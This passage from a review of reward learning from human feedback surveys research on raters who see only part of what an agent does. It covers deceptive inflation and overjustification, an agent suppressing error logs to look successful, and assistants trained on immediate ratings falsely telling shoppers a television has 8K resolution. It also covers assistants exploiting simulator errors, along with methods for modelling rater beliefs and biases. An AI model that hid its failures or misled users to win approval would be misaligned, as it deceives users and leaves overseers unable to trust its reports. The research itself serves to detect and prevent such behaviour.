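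$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid o(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau'), \qquad P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \Lambda\big(G_{\text{obs}}(\tau^1) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau^2)\big).$$

The usual algorithm assumes the rater saw everything. If a run always produces the same observations, the algorithm fits $G_{\text{obs}}$ and treats it as the true return $G$, so the agent learns to produce runs that look good. Fitting the policy directly, as in direct preference optimisation, has the same effect.

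Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's runs, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. If $J$ is the policy's average true return, its average apparent return is

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, both relative to the best policy and without reference to the agent's intentions. In deceptive inflation, the agent increases $E^+$ and has a higher apparent return. In overjustification, it decreases $E^-$ but has a lower true return. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

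If training produces a policy that looks better than the best one (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$) but is actually worse (lower $J$), its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. So either $E^+$ went up, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ went down, which is overjustification, or both.

### Hiding an error message

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and successfully installing CUDA earns 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the failure by suppressing error messages. If the log shows only the driver installation, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

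Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Logging everything returns ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 on average, and hiding errors returns ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3. A rater who thinks the two explanations of a silent log are equally likely values such a log at ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2. Hiding errors therefore appears to return ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5. The table compares this case with one in which installation rarely succeeds and the rater is more suspicious.

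| What the agent does | True return, 50% success | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% success | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs everything | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, it should stop after installing the driver, but the rater would take the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent instead attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to the rater than a silent log. This is overjustification, and the agent loses 3.5 points by it, compared with 0.5 in the first case.

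Telling raters to be more suspicious therefore does not always solve the problem. Honest logging looks better than hiding errors only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. If installing CUDA succeeds less than a third of the time, but sometimes does, no amount of suspicion makes stopping look best, because an agent that tries to install it and hides its errors produces either a visible success or the same silent log as an agent that stops. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would be right on average, but few people know an agent that well.

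Lang and colleagues confirmed the predicted switches in behaviour in small simulations where a program acted as the rater. Some evidence also comes from people. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check the models' answers and code.

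### What can be recovered if the rater's belief is known

If an algorithm is given exactly what the rater would believe after seeing each log, it can search for a reward function whose expected returns under those beliefs match the rater's answers. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines the true return up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity, which is the set of all changes to the rewards that average out to zero under every belief the rater might form.

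The CUDA example has such an ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks both cases are equally likely, adding 100 points to the reward for success with suppressed errors and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without them changes none of the rater's answers. An algorithm could choose this reward function and train the agent to suppress errors, even if it modelled the rater perfectly.

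In the other example, the ambiguity disappears. An agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log reports only failures, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as stopping after Python. But the states in the run that stops after Python also appear in other runs, and comparisons of those runs determine the return for stopping. The return for a successful NumPy installation then follows from the rater's average for the silent log, provided the rater considers that success possible.

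Lang and colleagues tried both methods on four versions of these examples. The usual algorithm never found the best policy, while the one given the rater's belief found it three times. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicts an ambiguity there too. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the return. If there is an ambiguity, the chosen reward function can be worse than if the algorithm had not modeled the rater's belief at all.

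### What a model of the rater's beliefs would contain

Nobody can write down the probability a rater would give to every possible run of a computer. Lang and Forré consider it more realistic that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole. Their model has four parts:

- the features that matter to the rater
- how strongly each feature is present in each run
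- how strongly the rater believes it is present, given what they saw
- any restrictions on the rewards that are known in advance

In the simplest version of the theory, the rater gives scores instead of comparisons. The true return is the sum of the rewards for the features that are present, while the rater's score is the sum of the rewards for the features they believe are present.

One of their examples concerns security holes in code. Suppose a rater gives 3 points for code that works and subtracts 10 for a security hole. Programs A and B both work and both have a hole, but the rater notices only the one in A, so A scores −7 and B scores 3. The algorithm can't learn from B's score alone whether the rater rewards or penalizes holes. With both scores, it can work out the penalty of 10 and correct B's score to −7, although the rater never found the hole in B.

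The algorithm can recover the true return if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater has thought they saw. So raters can often miss a kind of flaw, as long as they sometimes notice it.

Knowledge about the rater's values can also supply information missing from their feedback. In another example, a hand has to press a button on a small grid, and the rater can't distinguish an arrangement from its mirror image. An algorithm could reward pressing the button in one arrangement and penalise it in the other, because the reward and penalty cancel out in every score. If the algorithm assumes the rater doesn't care about the scene's orientation, it can recover the correct return.

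It is difficult to know that B has a hole and that the rater missed it. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model to find which features are present. To estimate what the rater believes, developers could ask the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré present these ideas as preliminary and have not tested them. They acknowledge that a model can imitate what people say without having the same blind spots in its internal representations.

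In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that existing belief models need somebody to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which does not work for open-ended tasks. They instead train a second model to search the full record of an agent's work for deception. Where such a record exists, this seems more practical because it doesn't require knowing what a person would have overlooked.

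### Rating advice before its consequences

A complete record of a conversation can't show whether the advice in it will turn out well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, study this second problem. Let $b$ be the user's belief about the world after the conversation, and $U(w)$ the total reward they would get from their later choices if the world is in state $w$. A rating given before the outcome then measures

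$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\big[U(w)\big].$$

An assistant can raise this figure by helping the user choose better, which increases $U$, or by making $b$ more optimistic. The rating doesn't show which happened.

In their shopping task, a customer needs a product with a certain feature. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the feature has a utility of −1. The utility of buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one has a utility of 1. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. An honest assistant says so, and the customer buys nothing and gets 0. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them had it. Until delivery, a customer who believes this and buys the cheaper of the two expects a utility of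 1 and so prefers the lie to the truth, but the actual utility is −1, which is worse than buying nothing.

Bootstrapped return could in principle attribute the customer's hopes to $\hat V$ instead of the reward. But to learn how bad it is to receive the wrong television, the algorithm would still need comparisons that include the delivery.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate what the user does after the conversation and what happens as a result. The rater sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

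### The simulations

The assistants were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which advised simulated users on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation involved three options with eight features, which the assistant could see and the user had to ask about. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the assistants on another 1,200 cases.

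The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model (PPO) or without one (DPO). The ratings run from −1 to 1. In the simulated outcomes, users learned only about the product they had bought.

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
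| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product without the feature they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet their ratings were almost perfect. As training on immediate feedback continued, the ratings rose while the true utility fell. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

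The training also affected performance outside shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises made-up information, Llama-3-8B originally judged 57% of question-answering items correctly. It judged 50% correctly after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 58% after hindsight training.

### The user study

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each person received a requirement, asked the assistant questions and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

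| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for learning from comparisons. One assistant served people much better than the other, but people rated the two almost the same before the outcome. Collecting more of these ratings would give a more precise estimate of a difference that is close to zero.

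The study was fairly artificial. Participants had no money at stake, the assistant's answers were written in advance, and there were only ten scenarios. A language model supplied all the training feedback, so people only tested the finished assistants. To check that feedback, the researchers asked 30 people about each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model on all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that agrees with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it on all ten about once in 20 attempts.

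Hindsight can also leave out relevant information. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for \$950 and one for \$770. The assistant trained with simulated hindsight said that only the \$950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the outcome did not reveal the cheaper alternative. Liang and colleagues point out that showing only the outcome of the chosen product may still encourage an assistant to conceal prices. They also tested revealing everything about all the options, which is easy in a simulated shop but seldom possible elsewhere.

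### Does a simulated outcome remove the expectation?

With simulation, the simulator predicts the outcome instead of the rater. The main benefit is that the assistant's words no longer influence the prediction. If an assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may believe it, but the simulated delivery still shows the actual resolution. Developers can also test a simulator against real outcomes more easily than they can inspect a rater's beliefs.

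This benefit depends on what the simulator's prompt includes. The simulator needs the conversation to predict what the user will buy, but its prediction of how the purchase turns out must not depend on the assistant's claims. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt when predicting the outcome. If the simulator treats the claim about 8K resolution as true, the original problem returns.

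They correctly argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what the assistant says. But the assistant can still learn to exploit them. If a simulator wrongly treats one brand as reliable, an assistant gets a higher reward by recommending that brand, without having to persuade anyone. The risk is greatest when the assistant's own model is the simulator, because both may make the same error. In the shopping task, using Llama-2-7B as its own simulator lowered the true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. But it is much easier to simulate whether a product has a listed feature than whether a medical treatment or an investment will work.

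Chance causes another problem, which the shopping task hardly tests because the features of each product are fixed. Suppose the ice at the pond fails 10% of the time, so that crossing returns 6 on average, while going round returns 7. A perfect simulator shows raters one outcome for each route. When the robot crosses safely, 73% of them prefer crossing, and when it falls in, practically none do. Crossing therefore wins 0.9 × 73% ≈ 66% of the comparisons. A reward model given only the route, not the simulated outcome, learns that crossing is better. It would rate crossing higher until the probability of failure reached about 32%, although crossing has the higher average return only below 5%, because each fall counts as just one lost comparison, however bad it is. Showing raters many simulated outcomes of each route at once would help, as would fitting the reward to the outcomes themselves.

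The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers $N$ steps after the conversation, the later rewards it leaves out can change the difference between two options by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min}),$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 points without any hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The result assumes that the outcomes shown are correct.

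### Learning from what users do next

Training on real consequences avoids the errors of a simulator, and several projects from 2026 train language models this way. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message. If someone asks for a yes or no and then complains that the answer was too long, the method compares the probability the model assigns to each part of its answer with and without the complaint in its input. Parts that the complaint makes less likely probably caused the problem. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that act in software, using what happened after each action.

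These signals are a form of hindsight because they arrive after the answer, but most arrive within minutes. They can correct an answer that ignored an instruction or a command that failed. But the customer with the wrong television would still thank the assistant at the end of the conversation, and training on that message would reward the lie. The new methods therefore complement the shopping task results but do not test them, because the harm in that task appeared only after the conversation.

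Users also struggle to explain what went wrong. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) often gave feedback that was too vague to act on, and several said they had trouble putting the problem into words. Simulated users have less trouble. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) reports fully usable feedback for 97% of the tasks in a data set with simulated users, and finds this feedback denser and more usable than that in its other training data. However, a language model judged usability by whether comments were relevant, specific and helpful for correcting the answer. Feedback can meet these criteria and still differ from what a real customer would say.

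Even perfect records of real outcomes would not be enough to compare two answers, because a person acts on only one of them, and how the other would have turned out is never observed. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) faces this problem when training an assistant to predict how users will respond to its drafts. The training uses the user's actual reply to the draft they saw, but a simulated user's replies to the discarded drafts. Developers could replace the simulated replies with real evidence by giving different answers to similar people and comparing the results, as in a medical trial, but some of those people would have to live with the worse advice.

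## Testing what the answers measure and changing how they are asked

Before training an agent on a set of comparisons, a developer can check how the raters judged. Researchers have already compared preference models on human answers, held partial return fixed, and changed what people believe about an agent. At least for human comparisons, asking raters what they expect and retraining in a changed environment are still proposals that follow from the theory.

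### Fitting rival preference models

The developer splits the answers into ten parts, fits each preference model to nine, measures how well it predicts the tenth, and repeats this for the other parts. If regret or bootstrapped return predicts the unseen answers better than partial return, the raters were probably looking beyond the events in the clips. In the delivery study by Knox and colleagues, the loss per answer was about 0.05 lower for regret than for partial return. Over 1,812 answers this adds up to about 90, which would make the whole set roughly $e^{90}$ times as probable under regret if the answers were independent. They aren't fully independent, because each person gave 40 to 50 of them, so holding out whole raters is safer than holding out single answers.

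Knox and colleagues knew the true reward and fitted only its scale. A developer who also has to fit the reward may learn nothing from this test. If a partial return model fits the optimal advantages as if they were rewards, it predicts regret-based answers perfectly, just as the regret model does. To tell the models apart, the developer needs a practice task with a known reward, or a reward restricted to a few features such as coins and roadblocks. The developer also needs pairs for which the models make different predictions, so complete runs from the same start are of little use if nothing is random.

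The best of the rival models may still be wrong, because they all use the Bradley-Terry formula. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the Bradley-Terry estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data when some raters pay more attention than others.

### Matching partial returns and varying the end state

This test uses pairs of clips in which the events are worth the same but the robots end up in different places, such as the two opening steps at the pond. A clear preference for the robot with better prospects suggests that raters look ahead. If the true split is 73 to 27, asking about 35 people would detect the preference four times out of five. Knox and colleagues ran a version of this test on existing answers by looking only at pairs with the same difference in partial return.

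A preference could also mean that raters care about the step itself, for instance because they dislike seeing a robot on ice. The developer could check this in a proposed second stage by moving the goal and showing the same clips again. If the preference changes with the goal, it depends on where the robot is heading. If raters still prefer the road, they probably care about the step itself.

### Asking what is better and what is more expected

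The developer can also ask raters about the same pairs twice, once with "which is better?" and once with "which is more expected?", the question behind the expectedness score. Some pairs should be repeated with the same question to measure how consistent raters are. If raters repeat their own "better" answer 80% of the time, and their answers to the two questions match 79% of the time, the "better" answers contain little information that the "expected" answers don't.

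People often expect a competent agent to do the better thing, so high agreement between what raters expect and what they call better does not prove that expectation distorts their answers. The most informative pairs are those in which the expected behavior is not the better one, such as an unfamiliar movement that works well and a familiar one that works slightly less well. If raters can see that the familiar movement achieved less and still call it better, expectation is the likely reason.

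### Changing what the rater knows

If answers depend on a belief, they should change when the belief changes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a study of driving videos in which answers changed with beliefs about the agent's ability, at least among confident answers. Running the same test for beliefs about the environment is still a proposal, but it could resolve an ambiguity that comparisons alone cannot.

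Three people at the pond gave identical answers about the opening steps, but for different reasons. Two feared a fall, and one of them cared about it far more than the other. The third only disliked seeing a robot on the ice. Suppose the developer now tells each of them how often the ice fails, and they believe it. The table shows the probability that each would then prefer the step onto the ice, with a fourth rater for comparison.

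| Rater | Told it never fails | Told it fails 2% of the time | Told it fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared the ice, a fall costs 10 | 73% | 65% | 27% |
| Feared the ice, a fall costs 90 | 73% | 27% | almost 0% |
| Dislikes seeing a robot on ice | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Judges only the events in the clip | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The faster a person's answers change as the stated risk rises, the more a fall matters to them. A stated rate of 2% is enough to tell these four apart, but the first two give the same answers if told that the ice never fails. People may not believe the stated rate, or may guess which answer the researcher wants. To check for these problems, the developer can ask afterwards what failure rate they had in mind, and include pairs on dry land, where the stated rate should not affect their answers.

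### Retraining in a changed environment

A reward that describes what people value should still be useful when the dynamics change. A developer can test this by changing the dynamics, keeping the goal the same, and training a new agent on the old learned reward. If the agent keeps choosing a route that has become bad when a good one is available, the reward probably contains judgements about the old environment. At the pond, an agent trained on advantages from when the ice was safe would keep crossing after the ice had thinned.

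Fu and colleagues did this with a reward learned from demonstrations, which they used to train a robot with two disabled legs. For rewards learned from human comparisons, the test is still a proposal, and it needs two precautions. One is to train another agent in the unchanged environment, which shows whether the training itself works. The other is to include falls in the original clips, because otherwise the agent may fail only because nobody ever judged a fall. If the true reward is unknown, new raters can judge complete runs whose outcomes they can see.

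### Making people fit the model

Instead of looking for the model that fits people, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the model. Their raters learned the rules and rewards of a game and then compared clips. The control groups received no further guidance, while the other groups received one of the following:

- The screen showed each clip's partial return, or its regret under the name "opportunity cost". Nobody told the raters to use the number.
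- Raters learned to calculate one of these scores in the delivery game and practised on twelve pairs with feedback. The lessons also covered how not to answer. The partial return group, for example, learned not to choose a path because the van might earn more later.
- Raters took the same lessons and then compared clips from a spaceship game with different rewards.
- Only the question changed. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", raters read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.
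- The question changed on a map with tunnels that lead to random places. Here "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage judgement by the change in expected return.

The table shows how many answers the target model predicted correctly when it always chose the clip with the better score. The last column shows whether rewards fitted with that model led to near-optimal policies more often than in the control group.

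| Change | Target model | Raters (influenced / control) | Correct: control → influenced | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Score on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Lessons | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Lessons | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Lessons, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
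| Lessons, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| Wording, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| Wording, tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

Displaying the score worked well, but developers can't do this in practice because it requires knowing the true reward. The lessons worked about as well as displaying the score in the game where raters had learned them. However, raters who took the lessons were also asked a new question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the lessons and how much from the wording.

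Wording alone moved people about 10 percentage points towards partial return but did not measurably move them towards regret. The paper's summary table lists a slight gain in accuracy for the regret wording, but its detailed results show a slight loss. On the map with tunnels, neither question significantly increased agreement with its target model. The question about where to start instead made the answers significantly more probable under regret.

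Agreement with regret had less room to improve because the control groups already followed it fairly well. Regret was also harder to apply. In the spaceship game, raters who had learned about regret found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned about partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale). They also gave themselves lower ratings for skill at working out the score (4.6 against 6.0). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning two games and a demanding calculation tired them out.

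In the delivery game, teaching people about partial return made their answers fit that model much better but made the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the clips, which showed random moves and gave too few comparisons between a run that ends at the destination and one that continues. This left the constant in the reward uncertain. Adding 50 such pairs with artificial answers led to near-optimal policies more often. Getting people to follow a model therefore helps only if they also see the pairs needed to learn the reward.

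The evidence on learned rewards is weaker than the evidence on answers, because the researchers judged it from graphs without a statistical test. In the spaceship game, lessons about regret seemed to improve the learned reward even though regret predicted the answers no better than before, so some of these gains may be due to chance. The tests on answers have a weakness too, because they treat the 430 to 500 answers in each smaller group as independent when only nine or ten people gave them.

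In the first study with lessons, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group, and only 1 of 11 from the regret group for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. The people who remained in each group may therefore differ in more than the lessons they received.

### Do trained raters still report their own judgement?

A rater who has learned to pick the clip with the higher "score so far" may be following instructions instead of reporting a judgement. The raters' replies support this worry. When the researchers asked raters how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, those who learned partial return in the delivery game averaged 4.2, and those who learned regret averaged 6.3.

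Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they leave the rater's reward function unchanged and influence only how the rater turns it into an answer. They also considered whether their methods simply taught people the rewards better, which should have made each group's answers fit both models better. Instead, each group's answers moved mainly towards its target model.

The distinction is sound in principle. A rater who counts only what happens in a clip still has to decide how bad a crash is. Untrained raters also follow some rule, and a neutral question leaves them to guess which one to use. But these experiments cannot show that training leaves people's own values unchanged, because the researchers assigned the rewards. For a backflip or a written answer, someone must decide what is good before marking raters' practice answers right or wrong, so the trainer's taste could influence the raters.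 Practising on a separate game with known rewards reduces this risk.

A developer could test the reply by teaching each rule to a separate group, fitting each group's answers with the matching model and comparing the learned rewards. If the lessons don't change people's values, the two rewards should lead to similar behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answers for a different purpose, to learn which outcomes are better from one kind and which decisions are better from the other.

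Partial return is the safer rule to teach raters who don't know the environment well, even if they like it less, as long as the clips are long enough to show the consequences.

### How accurate the model of the rater has to be

Training won't make people follow a formula exactly, so it matters how much error a slightly wrong model of their behavior causes in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that an algorithm learning from demonstrations can infer a badly wrong reward even when the person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every state.

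Suppose a person sets a dial somewhere between 0 and 1, and the algorithm is given a single setting, 0.6. People with one unusual reward function are a billion times as likely as the model assumes to choose a setting within a tiny interval around 0.6. If the interval is $10^{-15}$ wide, they still choose a setting in it only about once in a million tries, so the model describes their behavior almost perfectly. But the observed setting is in that interval, so it is strong evidence for the unusual reward function, and the algorithm fails to use that evidence.

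Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the model would have to be wrong about exactly the actions that the algorithm observes. The risk is even smaller with comparisons. They have only two possible answers, and if the model treats 10% of answers as coin tosses, a small error in the model can't make any single answer very misleading.

They also prove a more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D$ the average KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions in the states the person visits. Then

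$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $c$ measures how sharply the probabilities of the person's choices depend on the reward. Halving the model's error halves the limit. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again.

For a false belief about the dynamics, they show that

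$$D \le \frac{2\,|A|\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $r_{\max}$ the largest possible reward and $\Delta_P$ the largest error in the believed probabilities, summed over an action's outcomes. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is $400\,\Delta_P$. A person who misjudges the risk of a fall by half a percentage point has $\Delta_P = 0.01$, so the limit is 4. The divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads 99% of the time is only 1.6, so this limit guarantees very little.

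The experimental results look better than the limit. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. They then changed the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation, and the error in the inferred reward fell as they did so. However, the algorithm had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Each step also moved the assumed model directly towards the correct one, which real improvements may not do.

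Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because a very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite order. Their measure is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies the same way. By this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

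In the pond example, suppose the person's true reward includes an extra 1,000 points for a safe step out of M and a loss of 99,000 for a fall. These amounts average out to zero if the ice fails 1% of the time, but they lower the average by 100 points if it fails 1.1% of the time. If the person thinks the risk is 1.1% and the algorithm assumes the person thinks it is 1%, the person has 100 points' worth of extra reason to avoid the ice, which the algorithm has to attribute to something else. A wrong estimate of how consistently the person chooses does not cause this kind of error, because it changes only the scale of the reward.

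The disagreement is largely about which reward functions to allow. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, and their experiments vary only one parameter. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones with huge rewards that cancel out, and acknowledge that restricting the set may avoid some of the problem. A reward built from a few features with limited weights should therefore tolerate a slightly wrong model of the rater better than an unrestricted neural network, as long as the true reward has that form.

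For comparisons, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* proves a limit on how much error an algorithm's incorrect model of the dynamics can cause. Collecting more answers does not lower this limit. The proof requires that the influence of past states fades quickly enough.

### Learning the biases from data

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that a model of human behaviour can be improved by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried the second approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their example is a student who allows two weeks for a paper, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that ignores people's tendency to underestimate how long such tasks take could infer that the student wanted this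 result.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person gets from a reward to behaviour, then searched for the reward under which the network reproduces the person's behaviour in other tasks. Behaviour alone is not enough to identify the reward, because someone who maximises a reward acts exactly like someone who minimises its negative. They therefore assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. They also either used known rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks or started from a network that plans almost optimally.

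They tested this on simulated people in grid worlds. There were six kinds of planner, including short-sighted, overconfident and perfect ones. Each kind had two versions, one that always chose the action that seemed best to it and one that chose with random noise. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned with the inferred reward, averaged over the six planners in each version.

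| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network learns the biases, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network learns the biases, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Network assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network assumes optimal planning with noise | 75% | 85% |
| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network. That is true for people without noise, but for noisy people the exact calculation did far worse than the learned models, though a version that allowed for more noise might have done better. When no rewards were known, the agent earned only 3% without the near-optimal start.

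Later work supports modelling people more accurately. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors. Hong and colleagues cite a finding that a person with a known bias can reveal more about their reward than a perfect planner. For instance, a short-sighted person who stops for a small reward shows that they like it, while a perfect planner may walk past it on the way to a larger one.

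A similar approach could work for comparisons. Raters would first play a game with known rewards, and the developer would fit a preference model to their answers to learn how they judge. The developer would then use that model for a task whose reward nobody knows. This assumes that people judge the same way in both tasks. Encouragingly, regret predicted the control groups' answers about random moves nearly as well in the delivery game as in the spaceship game. But both are small grid games with points, and people may judge a robot's gait or a written answer quite differently.
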